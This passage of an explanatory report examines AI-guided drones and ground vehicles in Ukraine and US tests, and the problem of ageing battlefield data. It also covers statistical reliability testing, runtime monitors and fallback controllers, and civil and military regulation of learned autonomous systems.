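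Success may also mean something different for a guided drone than for a skilled pilot. CSIS says operators expect guided drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may disable a vehicle without destroying it, while a skilled pilot might aim for a particular weak point.

The choice of units and missions could also exaggerate the benefit of the guidance. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year. Commanders may have given these scarce drones to their best units or saved them for clear days and easy targets. To separate the effect of the guidance from these choices, a trial would have to turn the guidance on at random in otherwise identical drones and count every launch.

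CSIS adds that guided missions often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The same percentages would produce those numbers, so they aren't further evidence. At a success rate of 12%, a unit needs an average of about eight drones per hit, and at 75% it needs 1.3. Terminal guidance probably helps a great deal, because it deals directly with jamming and delay, but the interviews don't establish that it makes a typical drone four times as effective.

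### Fury

Ground vehicles can carry larger computers than small drones, and some companies want to put much more general AI models in them. Scout AI, a California company founded in 2024, is developing Fury, a model for military vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes it as a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions in ordinary language and outputs actions. Models of this type usually learn at least some of their actions from human demonstrations.

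In February 2026 Scout AI (2026) released a video in which Fury directed a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. After a commander stated the mission's aim, Fury wrote a plan and waited for approval. It then assigned each vehicle its tasks and changed them when a drone found the target. The mission ended when a drone blew up an empty truck.

Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that a model with more than 100 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, planned the mission. Models about a tenth of that size, on the ground vehicle and drones, turned its instructions into commands for the programs that drove and flew them. Jacobs says the strike took place without human intervention. This is compatible with Scout AI's statement that an operator supervised, because the commander had already approved the plan.

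The demonstration provides little evidence about how well vehicles learn to drive by copying humans. Scout AI says its planning software works through each vehicle's existing controls and leaves the driving or flying software unchanged, so a conventional program could have done the driving in a successful mission. In its February and April announcements, the company describes the planner at length but doesn't say what data the ground vehicle learned to drive from or how it handles terrain missing from that data.

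When Scout AI (2026) raised $100 million in April, it claimed that Fury "finally delivers" the ability for one person to direct many vehicles. But according to Jacobs, the company had earlier estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment. New Atlas reports that Fury can get around obstacles that its code doesn't cover. One staged mission against an undefended truck isn't enough to establish how reliably it does so, particularly since the company chose the mission and the footage.

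### A supply run in Ukraine

Human operators have mostly driven Ukraine's ground vehicles by radio. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground vehicles and drones, all controlled remotely by people. CSIS wrote a few months later that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to develop self-driving ground vehicles.

In October 2026 the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard announced that a ground vehicle had carried supplies along a 20-kilometre route and driven 93% of it without an operator. A person took over for 1.4 kilometres. *93% of route without operator* reports that the regiment calls this the first mission of its kind in combat conditions. The figures come from the regiment itself.

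Another unmanned vehicle had already travelled the route and used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to make a three-dimensional model of it. The supply vehicle followed this model, so it didn't have to find its way across unknown ground. It used cameras to find the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator could still change the route and set the speed for each section.

The regiment doesn't describe the vehicle as learning from human drivers. The vehicle may not have needed to, because a scanned route makes the correct path easy to work out, like the lane points in Kieto's simulator. But something has to scan the route under the same threat, and a new shell crater or a flooded track can make the scan out of date. The method is therefore better suited to a road that vehicles will use many times than to a single trip into new territory.

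The 93% is also a share of the distance, so it doesn't measure how hard each part of the route was. If the operator took over at a damaged crossing where the vehicle would otherwise have got stuck, the delivery depended on the 7% of the distance that the operator drove.

The commander of the regiment's ground-vehicle battalion wants one person to supervise several vehicles. Suppose one person supervises ten, and each needs manual driving 7% of the time. If they need help independently, two or more will need it at once about 15% of the time. Jamming or heavy rain would make many of them need help together, much as San Francisco's power cut produced more requests than Waymo's remote workers could handle.

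The United States has also been testing groups of ground vehicles. DARPA experimented with four that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The work may be connected to RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes an Army test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, possibly the same one, in which robots hunted targets and coordinated their attacks. Like the fighter trials, an experiment with simulated threats can show that the vehicles work together, but not how well they would cope with a real enemy trying to confuse them.

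### Why war data ages quickly

The Avengers team's first models became less useful within months. In early 2022, Russian columns were moving along Ukraine's main roads, so the team trained its models on video from fixed roadside cameras. After Russian forces withdrew from the north, their vehicles could no longer move freely along most of those roads. The team had to switch to drone video, which showed vehicles at different sizes and angles, often at lower resolution.

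This was distribution shift across a whole war, and smaller changes happen all the time. Soldiers cover vehicles with nets and branches, put out inflatable tanks as decoys, and change their radio frequencies. New weapons also appear, and Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound, needs about a week of recordings before it can learn a new type of drone. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026) that Ukraine's partners will need a continuing supply of battlefield data because it loses value as a conflict changes.

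A simple model shows how much ageing can matter. If a frame loses half its value every h months, a frame that is a months old is worth

w(a) = 2^(−a/h)

of a new one. Suppose a team collects 5 million frames at a steady rate over five years. If h is six months, they are worth about 720,000 new frames. If h is two years, they are worth about 2.4 million. These half-lives are only illustrations, and a single collection will contain both kinds of information. The shape of a tank's hull changes slowly, but the way its crew hides it can change in weeks.

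Seasons recur, so they don't fit this model. An image of a tank in snow is little help in July but becomes useful again in December, when it may be better than a newer one taken in summer.

Secrecy adds to the problem. Ukraine removes identifying information from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. A longer delay is safer for them, but it gives companies older data to train on.

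An archive may also contain too many successful missions. A drone's video usually reaches the ground by radio, so jamming can end the recording just when the flight becomes most instructive. Units may be more likely to save and label a clear hit than twenty minutes of searching an empty field. Fakti.bg mentions footage of drones being hit, so the archive does include some failures. The selection matters less for training a recogniser, which needs only good images of tanks, and successful missions can supply those. A policy trained to copy pilots would also need examples of pilots recovering from trouble.

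### Should the machine decide?

Supporters of more autonomy cite failed radio links and soldiers' deaths. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that problems with the radio link to the pilot cause most drone mission failures, and that drones able to navigate and track targets alone would no longer need the link. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to take over as much of the direct fighting as possible. An unmanned supply vehicle keeps its driver off a road that enemy drones are watching, and the Lava regiment hopes to use such vehicles to evacuate people next. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

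The main danger is attacking the wrong person or object. CSIS argues that AI can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but also lists decoys, fog and dense cities among the conditions that make recognition unreliable. Better recognition wouldn't solve the whole problem, because identifying someone as "infantry" doesn't establish whether a soldier may attack them. CSIS's paper opens by quoting a Russian soldier who saw only drones until he surrendered. The laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but recognition software may not distinguish them from other soldiers.

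People make these mistakes too, especially when they are exhausted and watching poor video that arrives two seconds late. A fair comparison would give human operators and the software the same scenes and count both kinds of error. Neither the 70% detection rate nor the 5% false-signal claim comes with such a comparison. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, supports developing military AI but warns that it is difficult to verify that large models like those in Fury behave reliably.

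Responsibility is easier to assign when a person has chosen the target. A commander chooses the area a drone searches, a company trains its recogniser, and labellers supply the training examples, but if the drone picks the wrong vehicle, none of them chose that vehicle. Fakti.bg reports that there is no agreement in international law on how the Geneva Conventions apply to such weapons. Most AI drones still need a person to confirm the target, but both Russia and Ukraine have used a small number that don't. Fedorov, who has since left office, has set up an investment fund that aims to bring a fully autonomous weapon to the battlefield in 2027.

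With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target but can't always call off the attack afterward. If the link fails after an operator has selected a truck, nobody can stop the drone if civilians then walk up to the truck. A supply vehicle that loses its link can stop, though it may then become an easy target.

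## How can anyone tell before a dangerous mission that a copied skill will hold?

Once jamming has cut a drone's radio link, nobody can correct its mistakes, so engineers need evidence before launch that its policy works. The most direct evidence is a series of trials without a failure, but it takes many trials to show that failures are rare. Engineers therefore also widen the test conditions in stages and add programs that monitor the policy during the mission.

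### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a policy fails with probability p on every mission, and one mission's result doesn't affect the next. The chance of completing n missions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A developer therefore needs about 3,000 missions without a failure to show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 missions. If one mission fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4,700 missions in all.

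| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of this record if the policy fails once in 1,000 | Chance if it fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |

A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 missions will almost certainly fail at least once in 3,000. To have a good chance of passing a 3,000-mission test with no failures, a policy needs to be about ten times more reliable than the developer wants to prove.

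Even if the X-62A had no failed attempts, its 27 intercepts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 10.5%. The intercepts took place on only eight flights, and those on the same flight shared the same weather and equipment. If each flight counts as one independent trial, the failure rate could be as high as 31%.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and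 injuries.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to measure their rate. RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, reported in testimony a rate of 78 injuries per 100 million miles for 2015. At that rate, about 3.8 million miles without an injury would be enough. Waymo's 56.7 million miles could therefore show a large reduction in injuries but not in deaths, because human drivers would average only 0.6 deaths over the same distance.

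The acceptable failure rate depends on the mission. A rate of 10% may be low enough for a supply vehicle with no one aboard, on a road where a driver could be killed, but not for a weapon flying over a town.

### When the count stops applying

The 3/n rule covers only missions like those in the trials. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Counting trials without failures measures reliability, but a dangerous mission may depend on robustness.

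The average failure rate over many missions is

P = Σ q_c p_c

where q_c is the share of missions in condition c, and p_c is the failure rate in that condition. Suppose a drone has flown 3,000 clean trials, 150 of them in fog. The overall limit is 0.1%, but the limit for fog is 3/150, or 2%. If the next mission is entirely in fog, the 2% applies. If none of the trials took place in fog, the count sets no limit for that mission at all.

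An opponent can also choose the conditions, so the failure rate may be closer to the highest p_c than to the average. The opponent may even find a condition that nobody tested.

Strictly speaking, retraining resets the count to zero, because changing a network's weights to fix one mistake can cause others. Lee's forest drone, for example, did worse after its second round of DAgger than after its first. Developers can rerun saved difficult scenarios on each new version, but this mainly catches faults they already know about.

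This is a particular problem in war, where policies and recognisers need frequent retraining to keep up with enemy tactics. A unit flying 30 missions a day needs 100 days to complete 3,000, so if it retrains its drones every month, no version will fly that many.

### Widening the conditions in stages

Staged trials limit the harm that a failure can do while the evidence is still weak. A typical sequence is:

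1. The policy runs silently beside a human driver or pilot, and a computer records what it would have done.
2. The policy takes control while a safety driver or pilot stands by. After each takeover, engineers use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it.
3. The vehicle operates without that person in a restricted area, at limited speeds and in good weather.
4. Engineers widen one condition at a time, such as speed, darkness or rain, so that they can identify the cause if failures increase.

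Silent running is an easy way to find situations where the policy and the person disagree. But it is an open-loop test, meaning the policy's choices don't affect what happens next, so only the later stages can reveal compounding error.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take about 18,000 trials without a failure. Engineers therefore have to assume that some results carry over, for example that a drone that copes with rain and with darkness will cope with rain at night. That assumption may be wrong if the drone relies on its camera in rain and on street lights in the dark.

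*An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes how the X-62A's developers also moved from simulation to flight, then used the flight data to improve the simulation. Chief test pilot Bill Gray told Copp that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". On the flight she reported in May 2024, the jet came within 1,000 feet of its human opponent, half the distance in the 2023 dogfights.

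DARPA plans to move on to more complex, multi-aircraft tests with its converted F-16s. But no test range can fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to win. James Valpiani, who then managed the programme, said that many hard questions remained about how well AI would perform in combat and how far it could be trusted.

### Noticing unfamiliar input

A policy outputs an action however strange its input is. To detect that a situation is unfamiliar, engineers need a separate calculation. One method trains several networks on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point, and measures how much they disagree:

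u(s) = (1/M) Σ (π_m(s) − π̄(s))²

Here M is the number of networks, π_m(s) is the action that network m outputs in situation s, and π̄(s) is the average of those actions. If five networks output steering angles of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 degrees, their average is 4 and u is 0.4. If they output −12, −3, 4, 10 and 21 degrees, the average is still 4, but u is 126 because the networks disagree much more.

Another method measures how far a situation is from the training data. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because a small movement of the camera changes most of the pixels. Engineers can instead compare the features h(s) that the network computes from the image:

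D(s)² = (h(s) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(s) − μ)

where μ is the average of the features over the training data, and the matrix Σ records how much they vary and which ones vary together. With a single feature, D is simply the number of standard deviations from the average.

Either method needs someone to choose the limit above which the alarm goes off. If 1% of ordinary frames exceed it, a policy that makes ten decisions a second will set off six false alarms a minute. To have only one an hour, no more than one ordinary frame in 36,000 can exceed the limit. Requiring three high readings in a row delays every real warning, and it reduces false alarms less than you might expect because neighbouring frames are nearly alike.

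In a recent simulation by Lee, a drone's disagreement alarm was silent just before all 27 of the crashes Lee examined. By the same calculation as for the intercepts, an alarm with that record would probably sound before no more than 10.5% of similar crashes, though the result comes from a single simulated system.

Some failures are hard to detect because the input looks familiar. Black ice can look like a wet road, and an opponent can build a decoy that resembles the training images. Conversely, an unusual roadside advertisement may set off the alarm even though it doesn't affect the driving.

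An alarm that flags unfamiliar images may be more useful before a mission than during it. Engineers could run it on recent reconnaissance images of the route. If it flags a third of them, they can choose another route or send a vehicle controlled by a person. A false alarm then takes up some planning time instead of causing a sudden stop. The camera and angle have to be similar to those in the training recordings, or the alarm may flag every image.

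### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance limits the damage a learned policy can do, even if no one has proved the policy safe. A monitor compares the vehicle's state with a set of limits, and a simple controller takes over when the vehicle gets too close to one. Engineers can check the simple controller much more thoroughly than a large network. The monitor has to hand over control while the simple controller still has time to prevent an accident.

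For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the monitor should apply the brakes when

gap ≤ vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this distance is about 37 metres. On ice, where the deceleration might be only 1 metre per second squared, it is 204 metres. A monitor that assumes a dry road would brake far too late.

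The monitor can also share the policy's blind spots. If both use the same camera and neither detects a lorry in the glare, the simple controller won't take over. A separate sensor helps, unless the same conditions disable it too.

The safety program on Lee's drone worked in a similar way. It prevented most of the crashes but caused more missions to run out of time. A limit that keeps the drone further from obstacles will prevent more crashes but may block the only way through.

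Regulators still need agreed ways to check such systems in aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of research from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

Runtime assurance also requires a safe action for the simple controller to take. A small drone can often hover or land, but a helicopter that has lost its engine must autorotate. In a dogfight, flying straight and level keeps the aircraft away from the ground but makes it an easy target. If the only way to dodge a missile is to dive below the minimum safe height, two safety limits conflict, and engineers have to decide in advance which matters more.

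### Handing control to a person

A person can respond to situations that no simple controller covers, but only if the warning comes early enough. Tesla's late visibility warnings show what happens when it doesn't. For a remote operator, the time needed is

t_video + t_understand + t_command

where the first and last terms are delays in the radio link. If the video takes one second to arrive, the operator needs four seconds to understand it and the command takes another second, the drone flies for six seconds before it responds. At 15 metres a second, it covers 90 metres.

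The operator also needs better information than the policy has. If smoke hides the road from the vehicle's only camera, an operator watching that camera's video can't see the road either. A safety pilot in the cockpit has other instruments and can feel the aircraft move, which is one reason successful trials with a pilot on board may not predict how well remote supervision will work.

When the link fails, a drone can't hand control to a human operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, reports that most uncrewed systems then fall out of the sky or drift off course. Engineers can program a drone to land, circle or fly home instead, but each option has risks. Landing may give the drone to the enemy, and circling uses up the battery. If a drone can neither hand over control nor fall back safely, detecting trouble won't save the mission.

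### What the rules require

Aviation and road regulators now ask for evidence about how learned systems behave, but their rules are at different stages, and military rules have separate aims:

| Rule or guidance | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's machine-learning guidance and 2025 proposal | Civil aviation in Europe | Guidance issued in 2024, detailed specifications proposed in 2025 |
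| FAA roadmap | Civil aviation in the United States | First version issued in 2024 |
| UN automated-driving regulations | Road vehicles in countries that apply them | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |
| Directive 3000.09 | US weapon systems | Reissued in January 2023, with an update due by 3 September 2026 |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. In the guidance, EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions and show that the training data represents them. A developer who declares an aircraft fit for snow would therefore need to show that the training data represents snow, and a good average score from mostly clear weather would not be enough.

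EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out a plan to base new rules on that guidance. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning, because each situation comes with a correct action. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, so the first framework wouldn't fully cover a clone improved by trial and error. EASA also planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

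The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged in its 2024 roadmap that aviation lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The roadmap sets out principles and priorities for developing one, but does not yet include a test that a trained AI pilot could pass. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that it gives no dates for AI milestones, while EASA's roadmap forecasts fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA also planned to ask companies to disclose their use of AI early in development, according to Urban Air Mobility News.

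The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its new rules for autonomous cars in June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the main requirements are that manufacturers have a system for managing safety, test vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep monitoring them after release. Manufacturers must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

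The drafters chose this approach instead of a single performance score, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That is sensible because a purely statistical proof would need so many miles, but it makes approval depend heavily on how critically the authorities read the manufacturer's argument. Draft guidance to the rules includes ways to assess whether a simulation is credible, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but said they shouldn't count as definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

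The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), deals most directly with opponents and changed missions. It requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or, if it has a radio link, ask the operator for further input.

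An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval must be reviewed again if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Developers must also retest changed software and monitor changes in the weapon's data inputs and use. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but doesn't set a minimum amount of training data or a maximum failure rate, so officials have to set the thresholds for risk and reliability.

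Some of the vehicles most likely to use copied skills don't need the strictest review. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, such as a self-driving supply vehicle. Terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs testing but not the special senior approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive that approval for urgent military need. The 2026 defence act includes a section on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

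The requirements may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. In the last week of that period, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* still treated the update as unfinished. CSIS wants the new version to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones that carry out the attack. The White House memorandum calls for rigorous testing but also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so the update could strengthen or weaken the testing rules.
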